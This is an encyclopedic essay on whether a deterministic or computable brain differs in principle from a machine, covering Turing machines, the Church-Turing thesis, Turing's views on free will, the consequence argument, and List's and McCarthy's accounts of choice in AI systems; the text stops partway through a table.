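# Brains, computers and free will: does a deterministic or computable brain differ in principle from a machine?

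## What it means for a brain or a machine to be deterministic, computable or voluntary

Free will, or volition, is the capacity to choose and start an action oneself. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people could have it if everything they do follows from earlier events by fixed laws. The digital computer extended this debate to machines. Many people believe that humans have free will but that a computer cannot, because it only follows its program. Critics make the parity argument that a brain may be as bound by fixed laws as a computer is, in which case being bound by them cannot be what separates the two.

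Much of the dispute arises because people use these words loosely. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore know the future as well as the past. This conflates two ideas, that the present determines the future and that someone could calculate it. For over a century nobody had an exact definition of calculation, so nobody could say whether the second idea added anything to the first. The English mathematician Alan Turing gave one in 1936.

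### Turing machines

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a person following rules with pencil and paper. In 1936, "computer" meant such a person. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a version with an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or nothing; a head that reads one cell at a time; and a control that is always in one of a finite number of states. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol. It makes the machine either write in the cell or move one cell left or right, and then change state or stay in the same one. If no rule applies, the machine halts.

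Two rules are enough for a machine that adds one to a number written as a row of 1s:

| State | Symbol read | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | move right | A |
| A | blank | write 1 | B |

If the machine starts in state A on the leftmost 1 of a tape that reads 11, which stands for two, the head moves right twice and reaches a blank. The lower rule now applies, so the machine writes a 1 and enters state B. It has no rule for reading a 1 in state B, so it halts after three operations with 111 on the tape. The machine is deterministic because no combination of state and symbol has more than one rule.

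If we add a third rule, the machine moves right and returns to state A whenever it reads a 1 in state B. It writes a 1, moves to a blank, writes another, and repeats this forever.

A Turing machine's rules form a finite list, so anyone can write them as a string of 0s and 1s. Putting all such strings in order gives every Turing machine a number. Turing discovered that one machine, the universal machine, can imitate all the others. Its tape starts with the number of another machine and that machine's input. The universal machine rebuilds the list of rules from the number and stores it on one stretch of tape. It keeps a copy of the other machine's tape on another stretch. Then it looks up the rule that applies, carries it out on the copy, and repeats. Given the number of the two-rule machine and the input 11, it produces 111.

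Here the rules are stored and read as a program. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, points out that an ordinary desktop computer is universal in this sense except that its memory is limited. Bédard lists other universal systems, including Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) and the video game Minecraft. The remark that a machine can do only the one thing its makers built it for is true of the two-rule machine but misleading about a universal one, whose behaviour depends on the description it receives.

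The same numbering can be used to define a function that no Turing machine can compute. Let h(n) be 1 if machine number n eventually halts when started on input n, and 0 if it runs for ever. Suppose that some Turing machine computed h. It could be altered slightly to make a second machine, which on input n runs for ever if h(n) is 1 and halts if h(n) is 0. This second machine is also a Turing machine, so it has a number, c. When started on c, it halts exactly if h(c) is 0. But by the definition of h, h(c) is 0 exactly if machine c does not halt on c. The second machine would therefore halt on c if and only if it did not halt on c, which is impossible, so no Turing machine computes h.

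This is the halting problem. Turing usually gets the credit, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the logician Martin Davis first posed it in this form in the early 1950s. The function h is well defined, since each machine either halts or does not. If a machine halts, running it will eventually show this, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a machine never halts. The proof rules out a single fixed method that gets every case right. It does not make any particular case unknowable, and the three-rule machine above, for example, plainly never stops.

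### Four claims about the brain

With this machinery it becomes possible to pull apart four claims that writers on minds and machines often treat as one.

1. The brain is deterministic. Its present state, together with the signals reaching it and the laws of nature, fixes its next state uniquely.
2. The brain's behaviour is Turing-computable. Some Turing machine could calculate it to any required precision.
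3. Somebody could feasibly simulate the brain, with an amount of time and memory that people might actually have.
4. The brain is itself a computer, and does what it does by computing.

The claim about computability includes the phrase "to any required precision" because many physical quantities, such as the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, are usually described as varying continuously. The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1985 that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system whose possible states form a continuum, because it works with finite strings of symbols. It may still approximate such a system to any required precision.

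Determinism and computability are independent of each other. Suppose a system's state consists of a step number n and the value h(n), where h is a function that no Turing machine can compute. The state at step n is always followed by the number n+1 and the value h(n+1). Each state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic. But a Turing machine that could calculate the system's course would compute h, so the system is not computable. Nobody supposes that nature obeys this law, but the example shows that a system's future can be fixed in advance without being calculable in advance. Some writers have looked for cases closer to physics. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1994), for instance, set out to give new examples of uncomputable physical laws.

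A system can also follow a computable law without being deterministic. For example, a program might toss a fair coin before each move and go left on heads and right on tails. If the coin is truly random, the program is not deterministic, because the same state can lead to either move. But its law is easy to compute, since any given sequence of n moves has probability 1/2ⁿ.

One has to be careful here about what "computable" applies to. The law of the coin-tossing program is computable, but the endless sequence of moves it actually makes almost certainly is not. There are only as many Turing machines as there are whole numbers, and far more infinite sequences of lefts and rights than that, so a random sequence has probability zero of being one that some Turing machine prints. For a system with chance in it, then, the useful question is whether a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities.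 (Many programs that seem to toss coins use a formula that only looks random. Those programs are deterministic after all.)

A machine that tosses a coin may give different answers on different runs, so it does not compute a function in the usual sense. *Mechanism and Effective Computability* raises this difficulty for machines whose rules leave several next steps open. A natural convention is that a coin-tossing machine computes a function if, for every input, it halts with the right answer with probability above one half. In 1956 de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues showed in *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* that a fair coin does not let a machine compute any function that a machine without one cannot.

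A machine without a coin can find the same answer as a coin-tossing machine by trying every way the coin might fall. It simulates the coin-tossing machine on both results of one toss, then on all four results of two tosses, then on all eight of three, and so on, running the simulation a little longer each time. At each stage, for each answer, it adds up the probabilities of the runs that have halted with that answer. The right answer has a total probability above one half, so its running total must pass one half at some finite stage, and no other answer's total ever can. The machine then prints that answer. This procedure may be far slower than tossing the coin, but it involves no chance.

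The coin does not have to be fair, provided that a Turing machine can calculate its bias. An uncomputable bias could give the machine extra power. The digits of a single number between 0 and 1 can encode the answers to the halting problem, and if a coin landed heads with exactly that probability, a machine could gradually work out those digits by counting heads over enough tosses. The extra power would come from the infinitely precise number built into the coin, not from randomness itself.

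A process can be computable even if computing it would take too long to be practical. The truth-table test in elementary logic decides whether a formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables, and a small machine can carry it out. But a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows a second. Similarly, Bédard notes that the known general ways for a Turing machine to simulate a quantum computer take exponentially more time than the quantum computer does. A brain could likewise be computable in principle but beyond anybody's power to simulate. Showing that a full simulation is infeasible therefore does not show that the brain does something no Turing machine could compute.

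A computable brain is not necessarily a computer. A Turing machine can calculate the path of a thrown stone, but that doesn't show that the stone is calculating anything. The computational theory of mind, which Rescorla discusses in *The Computational Theory of Mind*, holds that the mind really is a computational system. Its defenders must explain what makes some physical processes computations when others can only be computed. A simulation also calculates what a system would do, but whether it reproduces a property of that system, such as its wetness, weight or volition, depends on the property.

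### The Church-Turing thesis and the physical thesis

Two further claims with nearly the same name connect Turing's mathematics to the world. The American logician Alonzo Church reached the first independently of Turing.

| | Church-Turing thesis | Physical Church-Turing thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed method, a Turing machine can calculate. | No physical system computes anything that a Turing machine cannot. |
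| Subject | Methods that a person can follow | What the laws of nature allow |
| Grounds | Analysis of rule-following; agreement among rival definitions | Physics |
| Standing | Very widely accepted | Open |

A "fixed method" here means a finite set of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity, and that produces the result in finitely many steps. Turing argued that a person following such a method can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and needs only finitely many "states of mind", so a Turing machine could do the same work. Church and others started from quite different definitions and arrived at exactly the same class of functions, which many logicians consider strong evidence for the Church-Turing thesis.

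That evidence concerns people calculating by rote, not brains or physical systems in general, though writers on the mind have often applied it too broadly. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1992 that, by Church's thesis, a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, and that it follows "trivially" that a computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this inference because a person working through a sum is following a method, and nothing in Church's or Turing's arguments shows that the person's nerve cells are following one too.

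Müller disputes part of this history. He thinks Church and Turing meant their thesis to cover machines as well as people, and he cites Turing's statement that a number is computable if a machine can write down its decimal. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, Turing often used "machine" to mean a Turing machine, which would make such remarks much weaker claims. The dispute matters little for the brain, because Müller himself limits the thesis to step-by-step, digital procedures and thinks continuous mechanisms could probably compute functions that no Turing machine can. So even on his reading, the thesis doesn't settle whether the brain is computable unless the brain works digitally.

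*Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, distinguishes modest, bold and super-bold versions of the physical thesis. The modest version covers only physical systems that compute, while the bold one covers physical systems whether or not they compute. Someone who denies that the brain is a computer can therefore accept the modest thesis and still believe that the brain does things no Turing machine could calculate. Ruling this out requires the bold thesis or some direct evidence about brains. It is unsettled whether anything in nature achieves hypercomputation, which means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute.

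### Volition and the positions on free will

When somebody says that she signed a letter of her own free will, she usually means some or all of three things: that she could have done otherwise, that the act came from her, and that she did it for reasons. Determinism most obviously threatens the first claim, though how far depends on what "could" means. It may mean that she might have left the letter unsigned with everything in the world exactly as it was, or only that she would have left it unsigned if she had wanted to. The second claim rules out acting under hypnosis or at gunpoint, and for a machine it raises the question of the programmer's role. The third distinguishes signing from an involuntary twitch of the hand.

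Philosophers divide over whether such claims can be true in a deterministic world, and over whether they are true in this one.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world. A compatibilist need not believe that the world is deterministic.

Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that people have free will and that it requires indeterminism. A libertarian must therefore hold that the past and the laws of nature leave at least some human choices open.

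Free-will scepticism is the view that people lack the free will needed to deserve praise or blame. Sceptics can accept that people deliberate and make decisions. Many also think that indeterminism would help freedom no more than determinism does.

All of these definitions mention determinism or desert, but none mentions computability. The woman with the letter is also not claiming that no Turing machine could have calculated her signature. The coin-tossing program could have gone right instead of left with everything before the toss exactly the same, but it had no reason to go either way. Anyone who bases human volition on the brain being uncomputable or random still has to explain how either property would make an act more the agent's own.

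## The argument that a machine-like brain removes the difference

In his 1951 BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said he thought the phrase "mechanical brain" was reasonable, though most scientists regarded it as a newspaper stunt. He also defended a stronger claim, that if any machine can be called a brain, then any digital computer with the right program can be called one too.

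Turing's argument rests on the digital computer being universal, in the sense that it can replace any other calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. By a calculating machine he meant any machine that takes in data and prints out results. A programmer makes the computer calculate what the other machine would print and then print it. Turing concluded that if the other machine is a brain, the computer imitating it is a brain too. He also concluded that if the brains of animals and people are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

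Turing admitted that this involves several assumptions that people could reasonably challenge:

- The brain has to be more like a calculator than a bulldozer. He thought this harmless, since he was discussing brains and not feet or jaws.
- The brain's behaviour has to be predictable by calculation, at least in principle. Nobody knew how to do the calculation, and the British astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics makes it impossible even in theory.
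- The computer needs enough storage. Turing guessed at least a hundred times as much as the Manchester computer had.
- The computer needs enough speed, which he thought existing machines might already have.

The guess about storage was probably much too low. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing put the capacity of the Manchester machine at about 165,000 binary digits and cited estimates of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Even the lowest estimate is about 60,000 times the Manchester figure. But storage and speed affect only whether the imitation is feasible. The assumption about prediction matters more because it amounts to the claim that the brain's behaviour is Turing-computable, and if that claim is false, the argument fails however large the computer is.

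Turing then pointed out that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the behaviour of a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggested two ways to reconcile these. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, in which case the computer lacks nothing that people have. Or people may really have free will but show no sign of it in their behaviour, in which case even a machine that imitated a man perfectly would be a "mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two, but said that in either case the machine would have to appear to have free will. Its designers could achieve this with a roulette wheel, a supply of radium, or a mechanism that looks random to people who don't know how it works.

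A compatibilist would take another position: people really have free will, it consists in something like acting for reasons, and a deterministic system can act for reasons. On that view, the feeling of freedom need not be an illusion, and a deterministic machine could really have free will too.

### Lovelace, Jefferson and machines that learn

Turing was answering critics who had made similar complaints about computers, often without using the words "free will". In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected, in his lecture *The mind of mechanical man*, that a machine answers only the problems people give it, using a method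 its operator has prearranged. He thought the human nervous system, by contrast, had a "fringe" in which free will might act. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who examined Turing's remarks on free will in 2017, treats both critics as raising the problem of free will and determinism. A machine with a prearranged method could not have done otherwise, and a machine that originates nothing is not the source of what it does.

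Turing conceded that a machine can do only what its programmers order, unless it breaks down, but he denied that the programmers must know what they are ordering. A gardener can grow a plant without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated what they would do in a hurry. He suggested that people who think machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

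A program's ability to surprise its programmer is an adequate reply to the claim that its output must already have been in the programmer's head, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine originated anything. A lottery draw surprises everyone, yet few people would credit the lottery machine with initiative. Surprise also depends on how much the observer has worked out, so if surprise were the test, a machine could stop being original merely because its programmer got better at calculating its output.

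Turing's reply about learning is better. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely. In 1947 he had already imagined a machine whose instructions changed beyond recognition as it worked. He compared it to a pupil who learns much from his master but adds much more by his own work.

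It may seem paradoxical that learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react to anything. Turing answered that the rules that change are of a more modest and temporary kind. The universal machine shows how this is possible, because its table of rules stays the same while the instructions on its tape can change. An operator might therefore decide in advance how a machine learns without deciding what it learns. A critic can still trace everything the machine does to its makers and its lessons, but could trace what a person does to her genes and upbringing in much the same way. Turing made a similar point when he asked who could be certain that their "original work" had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

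Turing and Jefferson had argued about this at a philosophy seminar in Manchester on 27 October 1949. According to the notes of the discussion, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Jefferson accepted that breathing was mechanical but not that the mind was. Turing said that a machine that reached a contradiction could go back and look at the steps that had led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings did this, and Turing replied that mathematicians did.

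The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi then argued that people can specify a machine completely, but not a mind. Turing answered that although nobody had specified a mind yet, this did not show that nobody could. He said that it would be impossible to discover the program inside even quite a simple machine, and that people studying the brain are in the same position.

The following year, Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can know and act on, such as "stop at red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People obviously have no complete set of rules of conduct, but they might still obey a complete set of laws of behaviour, and Turing thought no search could ever justify saying that there were no such laws. The complaint that a computer "only follows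 its program" blurs this distinction, because a computer does not read its program and decide to comply. Its circuits change state as the laws of physics require, and nerve cells presumably do too.

### The parity argument in steps

These replies suggest a general argument against treating determinism as the difference between people and computers.

1. People commonly deny that a computer has volition because its present state, its inputs and fixed laws settle everything it does.
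2. If this is a good reason, it is equally good for anything else of which the same is true, whatever that thing is made of.
3. The present state of a human brain, its inputs and fixed laws settle everything the brain does.
4. Therefore, if the reason is good, people have no volition either. If it is bad, it does not show that computers lack volition.
5. Either way, determinism is not what separates human volition from the operation of a machine.

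A second version of the argument uses computability instead of determinism. According to this version, people deny that a computer has volition because everything it does is computable, but everything a brain does is computable too. The two versions need separate evidence because neither determinism nor computability implies the other.

Step 3 is a claim about nature, and libertarians reject it. Someone might instead object to step 2 that a programmer wrote the computer's instructions, whereas nobody wrote the brain's. This difference may be important, but it concerns where the instructions came from, while the reason in step 1 concerns whether the system is deterministic.

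Popular versions of the argument often claim too much. Ben Goren, a reader quoted in *A reader asks a question about free will* (2013) on the blog Why Evolution Is True, based his version on the Church-Turing thesis. He concluded that if humans have free will, then either every other computing device has it too or one must reject the thesis and accept the supernatural. But the thesis does not cover nerve cells, and an uncomputable process in the brain might still be natural. Even if some computing systems have free will, it does not follow that a pocket calculator does.

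Philosophers and scientists who accept step 3 still disagree about what to conclude at step 4. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people have the kinds of free will worth wanting even if determinism is true, and he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have them too. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene also thinks that decisions can be free even when they have physical causes. In a passage that Blum and Blum quote in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), he calls decisions free when they rest on unimpeded conscious deliberation. This condition excludes a computer for lacking consciousness but not for being deterministic.

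Others conclude that neither people nor computers have free will. The philosopher Derk Pereboom and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky both deny that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote that it seems people are "no more than biological machines" and free will is an illusion (quoted in Lloyd (2013), *A Turing test for free will*). Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, define free will as the ability to violate physics and conclude that no animal or machine has it. This conclusion follows from the definition alone, so it would also hold in an indeterministic world. They add that a deterministic robot may rightly believe it has free will, because computation takes time, and until the robot has evaluated its options it can still choose whichever it judges best.

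Part of this disagreement is about words. A sceptic like Pereboom can accept that people make choices, so someone could think that both people and some machines make choices, and that neither deserves punishment for the results.

The parity argument does not prove that any computer makes choices. Suppose a clerk refuses to let Tom vote because he is left-handed. Pointing out that many voters are left-handed shows that the clerk's reason is bad, but Tom may still be too young to vote. Likewise, a computer may lack volition for reasons that have nothing to do with determinism. The parity argument does not address the philosopher Dorothy Emmet's suggestion at the Manchester seminar that the vital difference was consciousness, or Searle's later argument that simulating a mind does not produce one.

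### The consequence argument, for a person and for a computer

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will, called the "consequence argument". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarises it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) in four steps, which apply as easily to a computer as to a person.

| Step | A woman signs a letter | A computer moves a bishop |
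|---|---|---|
| If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago determines today's choices. | That state led, through her ancestors and upbringing, to her signing. | That state led, through the computer's engineers and program, to the move. |
| Nobody can alter that past state. | She cannot change what happened in the age of the dinosaurs. | The computer cannot change it either. |
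| So, if determinism is true, nobody can alter today's choices. | She cannot alter her signing. | The computer cannot alter its move. |
| So, if determinism is true, nobody has free will. | She did not sign of her own free will. | The computer did not move of its own free will. |

The first step relies on the laws of nature as well as the past, and nobody can alter those either.

If the argument is sound, the computer's programmer did not make the real choice either, because the distant past also fixed what she wrote. Pereboom uses a related comparison against compatibilists. He imagines a man whom scientists have manipulated into committing a murder, and then a series of cases that increasingly resemble ordinary determinism. He finds no difference between the cases that would make the man responsible in the last but not the first. Many compatibilists reply that there is such a difference,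 or that a manipulated man who still responded to reasons would be responsible.

Aaronson sorts the main positions by which part of the argument, if any, they reject. Hard determinists accept the premise of determinism and the conclusion. Libertarians accept the reasoning but deny determinism. Compatibilists deny that the third or fourth step follows from the steps before it.

A compatibilist might object that "cannot alter" is ambiguous. The woman cannot change the past, but she would have left the letter unsigned if she had wanted to, and perhaps free will requires no other ability. Likewise, the computer would have moved a knight if it had scored the knight move higher. Critics of this reply point out that somebody with a pathological terror of pens might also have signed if she had wanted to, though she could not have wanted to. The philosopher Christian List gives another compatibilist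 reply, that an agent can have real alternatives even though the underlying physics leaves only one future open. Scoring a move highly may not be the same as wanting to make it. If so, the difference between the two cases would be the computer's lack of desires, not determinism.

Aaronson explores a way to deny the second step of the consequence argument. He accepts that nobody can now change whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. He is less sure about microscopic facts that left no record, such as the exact quantum state of one photon, and suggests that present choices might help select among the many pasts that look alike on a large scale. If human brains depended on such facts and computers did not, the argument might fail for people but not for computers. He says he is sceptical of the idea and thinks it depends on unanswered questions in physics.

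### Why randomness does not help

The consequence argument does not depend on determinism. Aaronson notes that one could restate it with the distant past fixing only the probabilities of today's choices, and he thinks this would make no essential difference. In the 1920s, however, some scientists hoped that quantum mechanics had solved the problem. Eddington wrote in 1928 that physics was no longer committed to deterministic law and had therefore withdrawn its "moral opposition to freewill". The physicist Arthur Compton suggested how tiny quantum events might be amplified until they affected the brain.

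The young Turing borrowed Eddington's book from his school library. In an essay called "Nature of Spirit", which Aaronson dates to 1932, Turing wrote that a person's will can determine the action of atoms in some part of the brain, and that the rest of the body amplifies the effect. Eddington also thought the mind had to "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour" rather than just wait for random events, and he conceded that this involved a degree of supernaturalism.

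Without that extra power, the theory leaves a person's decisions to chance. Eddington himself thought it beneath the mind's dignity to be ruled by uncaused impulses. According to Lloyd, the philosopher Karl Popper observed that a free decision is not a random one, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later wrote that a random event fits the concept of free will no better than a lawful one.

Philosophers call this the luck objection. If the woman's character, reasons and deliberation leave open whether she will sign the letter, then she signs in one possible future and doesn't in another, with exactly the same history up to that moment. Nothing about her explains the difference, because she was the same in both. Which future occurs therefore seems to be a matter of luck, and she has no more control over luck than she had over her choice under determinism.

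The objection applies even more plainly to a computer. Turing discussed computers with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that people sometimes credit such a machine with free will, but he declined to do so. Proudfoot suggests this is because a machine with a roulette wheel could have behaved differently only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped elsewhere, and the machine did not choose where the wheel stopped.

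In about 1951, Turing also proposed giving a learning machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to settle its choices, and noted that an experimenter could partly control its development by faking some of the digits. If a random tape and a faked one happened to carry the same digits, the machine would go through exactly the same steps with either. So if the random tape made the machine free, its freedom would depend on how the tape was produced and not on anything the machine did.

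Randomness may still be useful to a machine. Turing recommended it for finding a solution among many candidates, since a systematic search might begin in a large region that contains no solutions. This suggests that randomness can help an agent find good options, but it does not show that the agent chooses freely between them.

The American philosopher Robert Kane defended libertarianism against the luck objection by specifying more carefully where the indeterminism occurs. He imagined a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to work, and on his account she is trying to make both choices at once. This conflict causes indeterminism in her brain, so neither effort is certain to succeed. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. People can be responsible for succeeding at what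 they attempt even when chance might have made them fail. For example, a man who tries to smash a table is responsible for smashing it, even though a random twitch might have spoiled his aim.

This answers the charge that an undetermined choice must be a mere accident. It may not fully answer the luck objection, because nothing about the businesswoman explains why one effort succeeded and not the other. Kane's account also does not clearly restore the difference between people and computers. Engineers could build a machine that pursued two incompatible goals and let radioactive decay affect which of them prevailed. That machine would not be deterministic, so if it still lacked free will, this would presumably be because it was not really trying to do anything or had no reasons of its own.

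### What Turing himself believed

Scholars disagree about how Turing meant to reconcile free will with a determined machine. Proudfoot cites Aaronson and Lloyd for the view that Turing solved the problem by making the mind indeterministic, unpredictable or uncomputable, but both are more guarded than this. Lloyd reports that Eddington's book prompted Turing to investigate quantum mechanics and free will, but Lloyd himself thinks that quantum randomness adds no freedom. Aaronson notes that Turing later dropped the mysticism of "Nature of Spirit" but was still citing Eddington in 1951. He also cites a postcard of March 1954 in which Turing wrote "Science is a differential equation. Religion is a boundary condition." Aaronson suggests that Turing may have been looking for freedom in the universe's initial conditions rather than in its laws, though two short sentences are weak evidence for this.

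In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Turing's biographer Hodges (2002) thinks that nearly all of Turing's work after the war pointed towards a computable brain. He regards the remark about Eddington in the 1951 broadcast as the only sentence in Turing's writings that points to a physical process beyond Turing machines. He takes it seriously as a gap in the universality argument, and suspects that Turing was trying to close it with his late work on quantum mechanics. But doubting whether anyone could predict the brain is different from claiming that unpredictability makes people free. Later in the same broadcast, Turing said that a machine that only looked random would do just as well as one with a real source of randomness.

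The philosopher Jack Copeland, as quoted by Proudfoot, takes that remark to imply that a deterministic machine could convincingly imitate the brain even if the brain is partly random. On this reading, the machine's appearance of free will would be a "mere sham", but it would still be reasonable to call the machine a brain. This reading fits the universality argument well but the two ways out less well, because Turing called the machine a sham only under the second and did not say which he accepted.

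Proudfoot makes the more radical proposal that something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions. For a learning machine, she takes the normal observer to be a teacher who does not know how the machine works inside, and the normal conditions to be those of teaching it. She compares free will to colour. A tomato is red because of how it looks to normal people in normal light, even though none of its particles is red, and an action might likewise be free even though it is determined. Proudfoot thinks Turing treated free will as he treated intelligence, which he called an "emotional" concept in 1948. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

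This reading explains why Turing cared so much about surprise and why he thought apparent randomness would be enough. But he applied the word "emotional" to intelligence, not free will, so Proudfoot has to extend it. Turing's second way out also counts against her reading. He said he could not rule out that people have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it. This could hardly be true if free will depended on how people appear to normal observers. Proudfoot replies on his behalf that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should also doubt whether other people have free will, just as someone who refuses to infer thought from behaviour should doubt whether other people think. Turing made that argument about thinking, but in the broadcast he did not make it about free will. He also may not have had a worked-out theory. Copeland's introduction to *Computing Machinery and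 Intelligence* quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said the paper was intended less as a contribution to philosophy than as propaganda.

The comparison to colour raises a deeper problem for the proposal as a theory of free will. A chemist who learns why a tomato reflects red light still sees it as red. Turing thought intelligence was different. He wrote that someone who has found out the rules of a machine's behaviour may no longer regard it as intelligent, although someone who hasn't still does. If free will works the same way, it is odd to let the observer who doesn't know the rules decide whether a machine has it. Proudfoot can say that someone who knows the rules is not a normal observer, but she then needs a reason for preferring the judgement of the person who knows less.

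A hidden operator might also control a robot by radio. A teacher who worked with the robot for years could become convinced that it had developed a will of its own. If she counts as a normal observer in normal conditions, then on Proudfoot's account the robot has free will, although the operator made every decision. Proudfoot could exclude this case by requiring that nobody is secretly controlling the robot, but then whether it is free depends partly on what produces its behaviour, not only on how it appears. Proudfoot also accepts that moral responsibility may require a more substantial kind of free will, and it is hard to see how a teacher's impression of a machine could settle whether the machine deserves blame.

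## How a deterministic system might still choose

Compatibilists think people can make real choices even if determinism is true. They need an account of why signing a letter is a choice and sneezing isn't. Once they have one, anyone can check whether a machine makes choices by the same account.

### Comparing the options

The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gives an especially simple account of choice in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005). The agent first works out which actions are available and what each would lead to, then does the one whose result it prefers.

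McCarthy writes Result(a, s) for the situation that would follow if someone did action a in situation s. This part of the theory is not deterministic, because it gives results for several actions without specifying which will occur. A second rule makes the choice deterministic by having the agent do a₁ if it prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise. In his example, one action would leave greedy John with two million dollars and another with one million. John always prefers more wealth, so he takes the first. His choice is not random, but he has to represent both actions to compare them. McCarthy thinks the feeling of free will arises because people can observe this stage in themselves.

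Whether a system has free will in McCarthy's sense depends on how it works inside, not just on what it does. One program for noughts and crosses might work out where each move would lead, while another might look up its reply in a table. The two could play every game identically, yet only the first would have free will in this sense. McCarthy also excludes a frog that flicks its tongue at a passing fly, and a person who, after long practice, responds automatically instead of deliberating.

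He suggested a way to test whether apes predict the results of their actions or just remember them. An ape uses a lever to push a prize off a shelf to the left or the right, and the prize then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 64 arrangements. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could manage the rest without more trial and error, it would probably be predicting the results.

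A deterministic computer can have free will of this kind, and McCarthy says that chess programs do. But a system can consider an action that it is unable to take. A prisoner who does not know that his cell door is locked, for example, can consider leaving and decide to stay. The account explains how a deterministic system can deliberate, but not how the options it rejects could have been open to it.

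### List's three conditions

Christian List tries to explain this too. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a paper for the journal *Synthese*, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency.** It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
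3. **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The same three conditions apply to people. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets them all, unlike a sleepwalker. List leaves out stronger powers, such as breaking the laws of nature or controlling everything that formed one's character, because no judge asks whether a defendant had them.

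The condition of intentional agency draws on Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". Taking this stance towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and expecting it to act sensibly on them. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour people can predict usefully and extensively in this way. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of explanations that mention beliefs and desires as evidence that a system really is an agent, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

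He uses "belief" to mean an internal state that represents what the world is like, and "desire" to mean one that represents a goal or ranks possible outcomes. Whether AI systems have stable states like these is largely an empirical question. A language model that contradicts itself when a user rephrases a question may not have them. But representing the world accurately may help a model predict text, so training might produce beliefs as a by-product.

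When we explain why a woman voted for one party rather than another, we assume that she could have voted for the other. List concludes that anyone who explains a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals assumes that it has options.

For causal control, List requires a mental state to be a "difference-making cause" of the action, which means that two statements have to be true:

- If the agent did not have that mental state, it would not perform the action.
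- If the agent had that mental state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would have kept her arm down without that intention, and with it she would have raised her arm even in a different chair. Raising her arm does not depend in the same way on the exact state of all her neurons. If one neuron had been slightly different, she would still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm. Her intention is therefore a better candidate for the cause than her exact brain state.

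The same reasoning could apply to a delivery robot that turns left to reach the kitchen. Many different patterns of charge in its memory could store that goal, so the goal may explain the turn better than the exact pattern does.

### Two levels of description

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, rejects the common compatibilist reply that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have if she had tried. He adapts a logical argument from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. Suppose Ann is not trying to stand up, and she cannot stand up unless she tries. It follows that she cannot stand up, but not that she would fail if she tried. So "she can" does not mean "she would if she tried".

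List therefore sets himself the harder task of showing that more than one action can be possible for an agent in a deterministic world. His argument relies on the fact that people can describe one system in more or less detail. A very small system is enough to show how it works:

| Small-scale state now | Small-scale state next | Large-scale state now | Large-scale state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | B |
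| 2 | 4 | A | C |

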